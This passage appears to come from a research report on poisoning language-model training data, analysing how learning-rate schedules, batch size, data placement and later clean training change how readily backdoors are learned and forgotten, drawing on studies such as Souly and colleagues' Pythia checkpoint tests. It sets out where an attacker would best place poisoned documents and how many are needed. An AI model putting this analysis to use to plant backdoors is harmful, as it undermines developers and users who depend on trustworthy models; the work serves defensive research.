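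A more direct test used two models with 3.9 billion parameters. Both trained on the same data at the same settings, so the update weights were identical, but one started from random weights and the other from the model that had already seen 900 billion tokens. For the second model, all the new data came in the last few percent of its total training, where $x^m$ hardly changes. The two measured curves differed as the formula predicted.

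The curve is only reliable for comparing positions within one schedule. When the learning rate decayed to a tenth of its peak, placing code in the last tenth of the run gave a lower held-out loss than placing it at many positions in a run that decayed to zero, even though the TREC loss was higher. Bergsma and colleagues suggest that a model can fit a batch by memorising it or by learning something more general, and that the curve cannot distinguish between them. The distinction matters for a backdoor because the trigger has to work on prompts absent from the poisoned documents.

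### Why Llama 3 405B gained nothing from late mathematics

Meta annealed Llama 3 models on the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, two collections of math problems. The 8-billion-parameter model improved substantially on GSM8K's validation problems, but the 405-billion-parameter model did not improve.

Bergsma and colleagues attribute this to the learning rate. The 405B model's annealing covered the final 40 million tokens, during which the rate fell from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to zero. Each batch held 16 million tokens, so the phase lasted about three optimiser steps. With a typical weight decay of 0.1, these steps account for roughly a ten-millionth of the total update weight, so the model had almost no opportunity to learn from the problems.

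Nobody retrained the 405B model with a longer phase, so this is an after-the-fact explanation. A model that large may also have had less to gain because it could already solve most of these problems. But the arithmetic is hard to dispute, and it would apply equally to poison. A backdoor document in those last three steps would have changed the weights very little, even though no pretraining followed that could have erased it.

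Bergsma and colleagues compared their predicted curves with other published recipes. Feng and colleagues (2024) tried several starting points for their selected data and got the best results when it filled the last 40 percent of training, which matches a wide predicted dip. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 was trained on its selected mix for only the last 5.7 percent, where the predicted dip is much narrower. The agreement is encouraging, but of the two groups, only Feng and colleagues compared different starting points.

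### When the learning rate falls on the best data

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, argue that learning-rate decay reduces the benefit of placing the best data late in training. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens of web text, with documents ordered randomly, from worst to best, or from best to worst. They ranked the documents using a classifier that scored each one by its resemblance to good examples, such as popular posts from a forum for simple explanations.

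At a constant learning rate, training on data sorted from worst to best gave a much lower loss on high-quality held-out text than training in random order. This advantage largely disappeared under a warmup-stable-decay schedule, and random order was better under a cosine schedule. The benefit of sorting also shrank as the decay became longer or ended at a lower learning rate.

The update weights follow the same order. With these runs' settings, $\tau$ is about 0.23. At a constant learning rate, the last tenth of the documents, which is also the best, would hold about 35 percent of the total weight. That share falls to 6 or 7 percent if the rate decays over the last 18 percent of the run, and to about half a percent under the cosine schedule.

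Sorting lowered the average score on eight benchmarks by 0.2 points under warmup-stable-decay but raised it by 0.6 under cosine, where it had made the loss worse. Differences this small may be partly noise. The held-out text used to measure loss also consisted of top-scoring documents, so it closely resembled the data the sorted models were trained on last. A test for a backdoor would naturally resemble the poisoned documents in the same way, since the attacker cares only about the behaviour those documents teach.

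One remedy is to lower the learning rate less. Luo and colleagues got the best results with sorted data when the rate ended at about a third of its peak, and with shuffled data when it ended close to zero. Developers have good reason to keep a final rate near zero for shuffled data. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma and colleagues report that a 610-million-parameter model reached a lower loss with 80 training tokens per parameter and linear decay to zero than with 200 tokens per parameter and decay to a tenth of the peak.

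The other remedy keeps the learning rate constant and averages the last few checkpoints, which smooths out noise much as a decay would. With this method, sorting the data raised the average benchmark score by about one point. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on a small model trained on consumer graphics cards, also combines sorted data, a constant rate and averaging. However, averaging reduces the contribution of the last documents. If a developer gives six checkpoints equal weight, an update made after the fifth appears only in the last one and enters the final model at a sixth of its size.

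Luo and colleagues also imitated mid-training, with 29 billion tokens of less filtered web text followed by 5 billion of better text. Sorting only the better text did not help, but sorting the earlier text too gave a gain of 1.2 points. They suggest that sorting puts harmful documents that slipped through cleaning first, which lets the model forget them. They did not test this idea, but it amounts to using early placement as a defence against bad data.

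Sorting can also help for reasons unrelated to the learning rate. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) reports a run trained on a shuffled copy of the data that an ordered run had used up to its best checkpoint. The shuffled run beat the ordinary random baseline but did worse than the ordered run, so part of the benefit came from which documents the model had seen by then and part from their order.

### Starting the decay after the selected data arrives

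If a low learning rate limits the effect of late data, curated data should help more under a schedule that keeps the rate high for longer. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) tested this on a small language model. It compared cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules, each with and without a larger share of curated data in the last 10 percent of training. Of the four runs, warmup-stable-decay with more curated data had the best benchmark score, at 38.10. Under cosine, the run with more curated data scored slightly below the run without the increase.

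Both schedules ended at a tenth of the peak learning rate. When the last 10 percent of the run began, the cosine schedule had almost reached that level, while the other was only starting to decay. If that decay was linear, the average learning rate on the curated data was about five times what it was under cosine. The team similarly guesses that the model needs time to adapt to a new data mix, and that the cosine schedule leaves the learning rate too low for this.

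*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* gives the most systematic evidence, with more than 250 runs. The researchers trained their main model, which has 630 million parameters, on 200 billion tokens of web text and then on another 21 billion tokens, of which 10, 25 or about 48 percent were mathematical text. They either saved all the mathematical text for the end or introduced it earlier, mixed with web text, while keeping the total amount the same.

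At a constant learning rate, saving all the mathematics for the end gave the lowest loss on mathematical text. When the rate fell throughout the additional training, introducing the mathematics earlier worked better. This reversal occurred with all three amounts of mathematics and in a larger model that activates only some of its parameters for each token.

The researchers next kept the data fixed and varied when the learning rate began to decay. In all 19 series of runs, the best results came from starting the decay well after the mathematics data began. With 2.1 billion tokens of mathematics at the end, for example, the main model did best when the rate stayed at its peak for the first 60 percent of them and fell during the rest. So the model needed a high learning rate to learn the selected data, and it still benefited from a short decay afterwards.

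A simple theoretical model in the same paper explains the reversal. It treats some features as specific to the mathematical text, so that web text neither teaches nor erases them. If such a feature starts with an error $e$, the part of the final loss that comes from incomplete learning is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,h\,e^2\exp(-2hR), \qquad R=\int_0^T \eta(t)\,\gamma(t)\,dt,$$

where $h$ measures how strongly the mathematical text depends on the feature, $\eta(t)$ is the learning rate and $\gamma(t)$ the share of mathematics in the batch. At a constant rate, $R$ is the same wherever the mathematics goes. Late placement still wins there, but only because random noise from the other batches disturbs the feature, and mathematical text that comes after the noise can correct it. If the rate falls, earlier mathematics gives a larger $R$.

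A backdoor may be an extreme case of such a feature. If so, the formula supports the earlier inference from the Hessian that early poison has more effect than late poison when the learning rate is falling. Whether late poison could still have more effect then depends on how much clean training accidentally disturbs a backdoor, which nobody can infer from experiments on mathematics.

Batch size can play a similar part to the learning rate. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, analyse a simplified regression problem in which low-quality data simply has noisier labels. With a constant learning rate, the final loss behaves like

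$$T^{-s}+\eta\int_0^T K(T-t)\,\frac{\sigma^2(t)}{b(t)}\,dt .$$

The first term falls as the model learns, at a speed set by $s$. In the second term, $\sigma^2(t)$ is the noise in the data at time $t$, $b(t)$ is the batch size, and $K$ is the fraction of that noise still present at the end. $K$ shrinks quickly as the time remaining increases. In one simulated setting, noise added 99 time units before the end counts a thousandth as much as noise added at the end.

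With a constant batch size, the cleanest data belongs at the end of training and corrupted labels do the most damage there, because little time is left to average out mistakes. But if the batch size grows towards the end at a particular rate, the order of the data makes no difference, because the larger batches dilute the late noise just enough to offset its greater effect.

From this analysis, Zhu and colleagues derive a mid-training recipe in which the developer reduces the batch size when the selected data arrives, keeps it low for a while and raises it again at the end. On a model with 15 billion parameters and 108 billion tokens of mid-training data, average accuracy was 1.7 points higher than with warmup-stable-decay and 3 points higher than with cosine decay. A smaller batch gives every document in it a larger share of the update, including any poisoned ones. A higher learning rate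 also increases each document's effect, so recipes that make better use of selected data may also make late poison stronger.

### Retention of useful data and of poison

The general pattern of retention in this evidence should carry over to poison. A model retains little from its early batches and more from later ones, until the learning rate becomes too small for it to learn much. Bergsma and colleagues expect the curve to depend much more on the optimiser's settings than on the content of the data. They suggest studying whether developers could place undesirable data away from the curve's low point so that the model retains less of it. An attacker would want to place poison near the low point so that the model retains more of it.

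The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over to poisoned documents. The block of code in the placement experiment had about 12,000 times as many tokens as the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used. It also filled whole batches for a tenth of the run, so thousands of consecutive updates pushed the model towards code. A poisoned document usually shares its batch with hundreds of clean ones and appears long after the previous poisoned document.

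Loss on code also differs from backdoor success as a measure, because it averages over many small skills, each of which can improve a little. A backdoor is a single new association, and its success rate may stay near zero until the model has learned the association well enough, then rise steeply. If moving data to a different point in training improves average loss by 1 percent, the same move could make no difference to a backdoor, or it could determine whether the backdoor works.

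Research on memorisation gives another reason for caution. Biderman and colleagues (2023) looked for training passages that the Pythia language models could reproduce word for word. They found these passages spread about evenly through training, and order had little effect. Bergsma and colleagues think that exact reproduction is too coarse a test to detect the differences they measure. Lesci and colleagues (2024) estimated the effect of particular batches on the same family of models and found that memorisation did depend on data order and learning rate. A backdoor has something in common with what both kinds of study measure, since the model must recognise one exact string and respond to it in contexts it has never seen.

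## Learning a backdoor at different checkpoints and learning rates

Souly and colleagues took one model at three points in its training, trained it on poisoned data from each one, and tested the backdoor immediately, before later training could preserve or erase it. Other experiments vary the learning rate during fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a small dataset) and measure how well the model learns a backdoor. Together, these experiments give a rough idea of how much a low learning rate protects a model against poison introduced late in training.

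### Poisoning Pythia at three checkpoints

The checkpoint experiment used the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023, *Pythia*) designed the Pythia family for research on how language models change during training. The model card, *pythia 6.9b*, lists 154 public checkpoints, most of them 1,000 steps apart. Souly and colleagues loaded the saved optimiser state along with the weights and kept the original batch size of 1,024 sequences, so training resumed much as if it had never stopped.

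The backdoor made the model switch from English to German. To build a poisoned sequence, the team took 2,048 tokens of ordinary text, inserted a trigger of three Latin-sounding words at a random position, and replaced the next 300 tokens with their German translation. They would have preferred a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, but that can't be tested in the middle of pretraining because a model without safety training completes harmful text anyway. A switch of language is abnormal at any stage of training and easy to detect.

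The three checkpoints came from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of a 143,000-step run, or about 24, 50 and 99 percent of the way through. Each was trained on ten batches of only poisoned sequences. In the main version of the test, all three used the low learning rate from the end of the original run, so they differed only in how much clean training they had already had. All of them reached a high attack success rate (ASR) after about four batches, so a model that had trained on four times as much clean text was no harder to poison at this dose.

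Souly and colleagues also fitted a formula to their pretraining results:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\beta) = 0.0047^{\,0.37^{\beta}}.$$

They define $\beta$ as the amount of poison, and the formula matches the four-batch result if $\beta$ counts fully poisoned batches. The ASR is then about 14 percent after one batch, 48 percent after two, 76 percent after three and 90 percent after four. The formula omits the amount of clean data, which has a weak effect in the formulas they fitted to their fine-tuning results.

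The poison did not change the models' behaviour on ordinary prompts, but it made them somewhat more likely to switch to German after words that resembled the trigger. This side effect soon faded when clean training resumed. That gives an attacker a reason to poison early, apart from the backdoor's strength, because a backdoor that responds only to its exact trigger is harder to find.

In a second version of the test, each checkpoint trained at the learning rate it had in the original run. Pythia used a cosine schedule that ended at a tenth of the peak, which was 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for this model. In the settings of a smaller Pythia model, *1B deduped*, the warm-up was 1 percent of the run, or 1,430 steps. If the larger model had the same warm-up, its learning rate was about 1.06 × 10⁻⁴ at step 35,000, 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ at step 71,000 and 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ at step 142,000. On that assumption, the earliest checkpoint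 trained on the poison at about 8.8 times the rate of the latest one.

A high attack success rate took roughly the same number of batches at every checkpoint, even though the early checkpoint had a larger learning rate. This is surprising because, if a backdoor required the weights to move a fixed distance, the early checkpoint should have needed one batch where the late one needed four. One possible explanation is that very large updates overshoot and the next few steps have to correct them, but the experiment doesn't test this. The early checkpoint's results were also noisier, which Souly and colleagues link to its larger learning rate.

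### Limits of the checkpoint test

Four batches contain 4,096 poisoned sequences, about 16 times the 250 documents that were enough to make models trained from scratch produce gibberish. The batches also lack the clean text that would normally fill most of each one.

Such a heavy dose could hide a difference that matters to an attacker. If each poisoned document had a third as much effect at the late checkpoint as at the early one, a batch of 1,024 poisoned sequences might still point the whole update towards the backdoor. Both checkpoints would then need about four batches. But with one poisoned document per batch, the late checkpoint might need three times as many documents. The experiment rules out a very large loss of sensitivity late in training, but it could easily miss a threefold one.

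The team measured the ASR right after the poisoned training, when the early checkpoint had 108,000 steps of the original run left and the late one had 1,000. Clean training erodes a backdoor, as the next section describes, so checkpoints with equal ASRs at that point could still differ by the end of training. A fair comparison would require continuing both runs to the end.

The learning rate late in training was also not very low. Pythia's schedule ends at a tenth of the peak rate, whereas many developers now lower the rate to zero. Biderman and colleagues report that the rate decayed to zero in their first release of the 6.9B model, and that they retrained the model to match the smaller ones in the family. Under the older schedule, the rate at step 142,000 would have been about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, about 800 times lower than in the retrained model. In OLMo 2 7B's last stage, the rate fell below a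 tenth of the peak a little before the halfway point, so the Pythia test doesn't cover the rates used in more than half of that stage.

The test also did not include a change of data. The poisoned sequences came from the same kind of text as the rest of Pythia's training set, while a model in mid-training is adapting to a new mix. The checkpoint results therefore provide no evidence about whether that adaptation makes a backdoor easier or harder to learn.

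### The learning rate and the number of poisoned examples

Fine-tuning experiments use much less poisoned data. Souly and colleagues planted a similar language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, through the company's fine-tuning service. Each run used 1,000 question-answer pairs, one per training step. The researchers poisoned 0 to 180 of the pairs, in increments of ten, and spread the poisoned pairs through the run. OpenAI does not publish the service's learning rate, but customers can set a multiplier on it, which the researchers varied from 1 to 16.

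With the multiplier at 16, 20 poisoned pairs were enough for an ASR above 80 percent. With the multiplier at 1, the attack needed 90. If the number of poisoned examples $N$ follows a power of the learning rate $\eta$, these two results give

$$N \propto \eta^{-k}, \qquad k = \frac{\ln(90/20)}{\ln 16} \approx 0.54.$$

Halving the learning rate would then increase the number of examples needed by about 46 percent. If each example's effect were proportional to the learning rate, halving the rate would double that number, and the attack at the lowest rate would have needed 320 examples instead of 90.

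This is a rough fit through two end points. The researchers tested numbers of poisoned examples in steps of ten, so the threshold could be between 10 and 20 at the high learning rate and between 80 and 90 at the low one, and $k$ could be from 0.50 to 0.79. As a loose check, the fit predicts 62 poisoned examples for a multiplier of 2, and the team's other runs with this backdoor, which used that multiplier, needed between 50 and 90.

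The table applies the fit to some learning rates from earlier in this report. It shows how many times more poisoned documents an attacker would need at the lower rate, without counting any advantage from better retention.

| Comparison | Learning rate falls by a factor of | Increase in documents, rough fit | Increase if effect is proportional to the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear decay to zero, 50% and 90% of the run | 5 | 2.4 times | 5 times |
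| OLMo 2 7B, peak and start of last stage | 5.4 | 2.5 times | 5.4 times |
| Pythia 6.9B, steps 35,000 and 142,000 | 8.8 | 3.3 times | 8.8 times |
| Linear decay to zero, 50% and 99% of the run | 50 | 8.4 times | 50 times |

On these figures, a document at the 90 percent mark of a linear decay would have to keep 2.4 times as much of its effect as one at the halfway point to be equally useful to the attacker. At the 99 percent mark, it would have to keep more than eight times as much, or about 22 times with $k$ at 0.79. A 2.4-fold difference seems quite possible, and an eightfold one much less so. The estimate for Pythia is a threefold difference, which the checkpoint test could have missed.

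The fit probably understates how much a low learning rate hinders poisoning late in training. The multiplier applied to the whole fine-tuning run, so a higher rate increased the effect of both the poisoned examples and the later clean examples, which could weaken the backdoor. The 90 and 20 examples therefore reflect how well the model retained the backdoor as well as how readily it learned it. If only the poisoned steps had used a lower rate, the number of poisoned examples needed might have risen faster. Fine-tuning on one example at a time is also very different from pretraining on batches of a thousand, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the service updates all of the model's weights.

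Experiments on an open model, where the training method is known, gave the same general result. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Each run used 10,000 examples, a batch size of 32 and a constant learning rate, which the team varied between runs. The attack could reach a high attack success rate at a range of learning rates, but it needed more poisoned examples at lower ones. The team repeated each setting five times and reported the median, which makes this comparison more reliable than the one for GPT-3.5-turbo.

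These runs spread the poison evenly, so the poisoned and clean examples had the same low learning rate. The later comparison of positions covers runs with a falling rate, where poison at the start or end of fine-tuning has a different learning rate from the rest of the data.

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) had noticed the effect of the learning rate some years earlier, while looking for a defence. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, they trained models to treat the phrase "James Bond" as a sign of a positive text. They took negative texts containing the phrase, labelled them as positive and mixed them into the training data for tasks such as judging film reviews. They then gave the model new negative texts with the phrase and counted how often it classified them as positive.

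With 100 such examples, a 3-billion-parameter model made this mistake 92.8 percent of the time after ten passes over the data at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Reducing the rate to 10⁻⁶ lowered the figure to 29.9 percent but also reduced ordinary accuracy by 8 percent. Developers who use a low learning rate in the last stage avoid some of this loss of accuracy, because the model has already learned most of what it knows at a higher rate. However, they benefit less from their selected data, as the experiments with late mathematics and code showed.

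### Training steps and poisoned documents

Learning a backdoor may depend on the number of updates that contain poison as well as the number of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues got this idea from another set of experiments, in which they resumed Pythia's training from step 71,000. They varied the share of poisoned sequences in a poisoned batch (10, 25 or 50 percent) and how often such a batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth step).

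For a given share of poison per batch, the model needed about the same number of poisoned sequences to learn the backdoor whether the poisoned batches were consecutive or separated by four clean batches. But it needed more poisoned sequences in total when they made up a larger share of each poisoned batch, so spreading them over several batches was more efficient than filling half of one batch with them.

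They hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of gradient steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. Clean batches can come between these steps with little harm to the learning. Under this hypothesis, the model must update its weights on some poisoned text before it processes the next. Five hundred poisoned sequences in one batch produce only one update, and the model processes them all with the same weights.

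AdamW plausibly explains this, though Souly and colleagues do not give this explanation. Doubling the number of poisoned sequences in a batch roughly doubles the part of the gradient that comes from poison. But AdamW rescales the update, so adding more poison barely changes the update's length once poison dominates the gradient. Pythia's training also capped the overall size of the gradient at each step. Under these conditions, the learning rate limits how far one batch can move the weights, however much poison it contains.

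The number of steps and the number of poisoned documents both matter. Raising the share of poison in each batch reduced the number of steps needed, which would not happen if only steps counted, and four steps of pure poison achieved what might take a hundred or more with a single poisoned document in each batch. But the reduction from raising the share was slight, whereas five times the poison per batch would cut the steps to a fifth if only documents counted.

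Wan and colleagues also tried stopping after two passes over the data at the ordinary learning rate, and the poison then succeeded 21.4 percent of the time. In the run with ten passes at a tenth of that rate, it succeeded 29.9 percent of the time, and the model lost more ordinary accuracy. If the rate stayed constant within each run, the learning rates in the shorter run added up to twice the total for the longer one. The poison's greater success in the longer run would make sense if repeated updates help a backdoor even when each one is small. But this is only one comparison, and Wan and colleagues found that results varied between training runs.

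In most attacks on pretraining, the number of training steps that include poison is about the same as the number of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also ran 300-step tests in which poison made up 0.1 to 5 percent of the data, and success tracked the number of poisoned sequences across that range. When poison is rarer than that, nearly every poisoned document is in a different batch. If an attacker placed 250 documents at random among the 12,000 or so steps of OLMo 2 7B's last stage, only two or three pairs would probably share a batch.

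Llama 3 405B's final annealing phase lasted about three optimiser steps, so an attacker could have influenced at most three successive updates there, no matter how many poisoned documents got in. Larger batches also reduce the number of updates, because they divide the same amount of text into fewer steps. Using them in the last stage would give an attacker fewer chances to build up a backdoor, but the developer's selected data would also produce fewer updates.

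### General damage from heavy poisoning

A model can also become more or less sensitive to bad data in general as it trains. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied how poison affects a model's predictions on clean text. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text poisoned with a trigger followed by either gibberish or French text. They used much more poison than a backdoor needs because they wanted to measure overall damage.

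They compared the perplexity of each poisoned model on clean text with that of a matching clean model. The damage from a poisoned share $\varepsilon$ of the training tokens roughly followed

$$\frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}.$$

Here $C$ sets the overall level of damage, and $a$ determines how quickly the damage grows with the amount of poison. Doubling the poison doubles the damage if $a$ is 1 and multiplies it by 2.8 if $a$ is 1.5. Both numbers changed during training and differed between models. Both were higher for larger models at the end of the training budgets that Halder and colleagues chose.

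A simple argument predicts an exponent of 2. A small share of poison $\varepsilon$ shifts the best weights by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. Before the shift, the clean loss is at its minimum, where it is flat, so it rises only with the square of the shift. Halder and colleagues prove this for well-behaved loss functions and then investigate why real models depart from it.

Their proposed explanation is that training stops before the model has learned everything it could. In their approximation, the influence of poison along one direction in the space of weights grows in proportion to

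$$\frac{1-e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the curvature of the loss in that direction and $T$ is the sum of the learning rates over the training steps in question. In a steep direction, the influence soon levels off at $1/\lambda$. In a nearly flat one, it is close to $T$ and keeps growing as training continues. Halder and colleagues argue that poison does much of its work in the flat directions, where a small push can eventually move the weights a long way. They support the assumption about flat directions with measurements on one model of 168 million parameters, but describe the link to real language models as a hypothesis.

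Training at a low learning rate adds little to $T$, so this approximation suggests that poison confined to a late stretch at a low learning rate would build up little influence in the flat directions, where the earlier argument from the Hessian would place a backdoor. The formula does not account for clean training after the poison stops.

Halder and colleagues always inserted the poison at random positions throughout the training data, so a model at a later checkpoint had trained on more poison and more clean text, and its learning rate had fallen. The drift in $C$ and $a$ could come from any of these changes. Their published curves also measure only the damage on clean text, and a backdoor made from 250 documents can work well while causing almost none.

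## How clean training afterwards weakens a backdoor

A backdoor weakens when a model continues training on clean text, even if that text never contains the trigger. The more slowly it weakens, the less an attacker gains by poisoning late rather than early, because early poison keeps more of its effect. Souly and colleagues measured this weakening directly over a few thousand training steps. Studies of how models forget facts and memorised text cover longer stretches of training and more settings, but backdoors may not fade at the same speed.

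### Clean pretraining after the poison stops

One test began at step 142,000 of Pythia 6.9B's 143,000-step run. The researchers planted the language-switching backdoor with five batches of poisoned sequences, then trained the model on clean text for the remaining 995 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so it dropped about as much between the 10th and 100th clean steps as between the 100th and the last. The backdoor still worked some of the time when the run ended.

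A logarithmic decline limits the advantage of late poison. If the ASR falls by $b$ percentage points with every tenfold increase in clean steps, a backdoor followed by $t_1$ steps ends up below one followed by $t_2$ steps by

$$b\,\log_{10}\frac{t_1}{t_2}.$$

In a run as long as OLMo 2 7B's, about 465,000 steps follow the halfway mark, 93,000 follow the 90 percent mark and 9,300 follow the 99 percent mark. If $b$ were, for example, 10, a backdoor planted at the 90 percent mark would end training 7 points stronger than one planted at the halfway mark, and one planted at the 99 percent mark would end 17 points stronger. However, a pattern seen over 995 steps at a low learning rate may not hold over hundreds of thousands of steps.

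Souly and colleagues also resumed training from step 71,000 with three different mixtures of poisoned and clean data. They trained on each mixture until the attack success rate (ASR) was close to 100 percent, then on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps. The ASR fell along a different curve for each mixture. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The researchers tested only three mixtures, so they draw no conclusion about which ones produce the longest-lasting backdoors.

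Models with an ASR near 100 percent can differ greatly in how well they have learned a backdoor. Suppose one model switches to German 99 percent of the time and another 99.999 percent of the time. They would be hard to distinguish with a test on a few hundred prompts. If clean training then reduces the log-odds of switching by 4.6 in both, the weaker backdoor drops to 50 percent and the stronger one only to 99.9 percent. This could explain why backdoors with the same starting ASR decay differently, but not why two of the curves crossed, since those backdoors must have differed in something besides their initial strength.

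In the test from step 142,000, near-trigger accuracy climbed back to nearly 100 percent while the ASR was still declining slowly. The recovery took fewer than 1,000 steps at the lowest learning rate of the run, so the greater precision that makes early poison harder to find develops quickly. Most poisoned documents in a last stage of 12,000 steps would probably appear early enough for this to happen before training ends.

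### Why unrelated text weakens a backdoor

A language model stores many associations in the same weights, so an update that helps with clean text can disturb a backdoor by accident. Let $L$ be the loss on triggered prompts, which is low when the model gives the attacker's response. If a clean training step moves the weights by $\delta$, this loss changes by about

$$\nabla L^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta,$$

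where $H$ is the Hessian of $L$. The $\nabla L^{\top}\delta$ part is positive when clean text pushes against the backdoor and negative when it happens to strengthen it. For text that has nothing to do with the trigger, these pushes mostly cancel out over many steps.

The term with $H$ does not cancel out. Once the model has learned the backdoor well, $L$ is near a minimum, where a small movement in any direction either raises it or leaves it about the same. Many accidental movements therefore add up and weaken the backdoor, even though none of the data contradicts it. If the size of an update is proportional to the learning rate, halving the rate halves any consistent push against the backdoor but cuts the accidental damage to a quarter.

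Weight decay also shrinks what the poison added to the weights, but it can explain very little of the decline after step 142,000. The learning rate there was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, so with a typical weight decay of 0.1, 995 steps would shrink the poison's contribution by only 0.12 percent.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, tested how weight decay affects the forgetting of memorised benchmark questions. They inserted multiple-choice questions into the training data of a 124-million-parameter model and measured how much better it did on them than on similar questions it had never seen. They then continued training on clean text with four strengths of weight decay. Stronger weight decay made the model forget faster, but forgetting was always faster than weight decay alone would predict. The model also forgot a great deal without weight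 decay, though somewhat more slowly.

The drift that Bergsma and colleagues had to correct for can also stop a backdoor from working, because the weights that produce the German text depend on how earlier layers represent the trigger.

New text seems to be important for forgetting. When Bordt and colleagues repeatedly trained their model on the same 100 million tokens, its advantage on the inserted questions levelled off above zero. A developer who repeats a small selected dataset many times in the last stage might therefore erase less of a backdoor than one who trains on fresh documents for the same number of steps.

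### How fast models forget facts and benchmark questions

Experiments with invented facts show the same logarithmic pattern as the backdoor. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed training OLMo 7B, an earlier relative of OLMo 2, and inserted short passages about things that do not exist, such as a government of Mars. In the main experiments, they inserted each passage ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or in paraphrase. The log-probability that the model gave to a key phrase from the passage jumped after each insertion, then fell partway back before the next one.

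Chang and colleagues measured the share of the gain that remained, $R$, at different times after the last peak. Between steps $t_1$ and $t_2$, it changed by approximately

$$R(t_2)-R(t_1) \approx -a\,\log\frac{t_2}{t_1},$$

where a larger $a$ means faster forgetting. For word-for-word repeats, $a$ was 0.26 at a checkpoint from early in training (170 billion tokens), 0.25 at a middle one (500 billion) and 0.20 at a late one (1.5 trillion). With the logarithm taken to base 10, which fits the gains still present about 1,000 steps after the last insertion, the model lost a quarter of its gain with every tenfold increase in steps at the middle checkpoint and a fifth at the late one.

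This difference in slope strongly affects how long a fact is retained. If the whole gain is present after one step and the line continues, the fact is gone after 10,000 steps when $a$ is 0.25 and after 100,000 steps when $a$ is 0.20. This calculation extends the line far beyond the measurements.

When Chang and colleagues cut the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128, the model gained more from each insertion but also forgot faster. They estimated that it would lose the whole gain after dozens of times fewer tokens. If backdoors behave similarly, a mid-training recipe with smaller batches, such as the one from Zhu and colleagues, would make the model learn late poison more strongly but forget it sooner. Smaller batches would most strengthen poison placed near the end of training, since the model would have little time left to forget it.

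When tested on recalling a sentence exactly, the model forgot word-for-word repeats faster than paraphrases at all three checkpoints. Backdoor documents fall somewhere between the two, because they share a trigger and a kind of response but usually have different text around them.

Bordt and colleagues tracked forgetting for much longer. They inserted up to 144 copies of each benchmark question between the 2.5 billionth and 5 billionth training tokens of a 124-million-parameter model. After 2.5 billion clean tokens, the model still did better on the inserted questions, even those with only four copies. After 12.5 billion clean tokens, the advantage had disappeared for all of them.

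The same happened in larger models. At an intermediate checkpoint of OLMo 7B, four copies of each question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on average. A further 25,000 steps of clean training, 13 percent of the remaining run, removed 87 percent of that gain. A model with about 1 billion parameters lost 96 percent of a 15-point gain in 1 percent of its remaining run. The two forgetting curves matched closely once Bordt and colleagues allowed the larger model 5.9 times as many tokens, the ratio of the models' sizes.

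If backdoors follow the same rule, it could help explain why 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. Between poisoned documents, the 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model. But it was also about 20 times as large, so it may have forgotten no more of the backdoor in between.

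### Text inserted early or late in pretraining

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) compared early and late placement over whole training runs. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each and inserted book passages, invented biographies and benchmark questions into the data, with up to 256 copies of each text. For four of the models, the inserted text appeared only in one quarter of training, a different quarter for each. For two others, it appeared only in the first or the second half.

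The finished model had not memorised text that appeared only in the first quarter of training. Earlier checkpoints show that the model learned some of it, then forgot it once the copies stopped. Text in the last quarter left the strongest traces, even compared with the same text spread evenly through training. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend placing sensitive data early in training to protect privacy.

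This is good evidence that late text can have more effect on a finished model, but the experiment measures learning and forgetting together. A quarter of the run is also much longer than most final stages. OLMo 2 7B's final stage covers just over 1 percent of training, and the result for the last quarter doesn't show whether text in the last 1 percent of the run had more or less effect than text in the rest of that quarter.

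Bordt and colleagues found a different pattern when they placed copies of benchmark questions at random and grouped the questions by where their copies fell. Questions concentrated early in training had the least effect, but those with evenly spaced copies had more effect than those concentrated near the end. The researchers suggest that spaced repetition helps a model remember. Their result is not directly comparable with that of Wei and colleagues, who put every copy in the same quarter, because random placement produced only a mild concentration.

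In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) planted backdoors during pretraining. They retrained the roughly 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens and ran ten experiments in the same run, including a backdoor that makes the model reveal its prompt. The backdoor worked in the finished model, although the learning rate had fallen linearly to zero over the last 10,000 of 100,000 steps. But by default they spread the experimental data evenly through training, so there was no long stretch of clean training after the poison in which to measure retention.

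Other parts of that run are more informative about forgetting. The model's predictions for three ordinary batches improved sharply right after it trained on them, but it then lost much of the improvement. Bordt and Pawelczyk also added small amounts of random noise to the model's input for some training text, as a watermark they could later detect in the model. Watermarks added later in training were easier to detect. Unlike a backdoor, a watermark isn't meant to change the model's behaviour, but the result shows that recent data can still have more influence on a model when the learning rate decays to zero.

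### Rare triggers and ordinary facts

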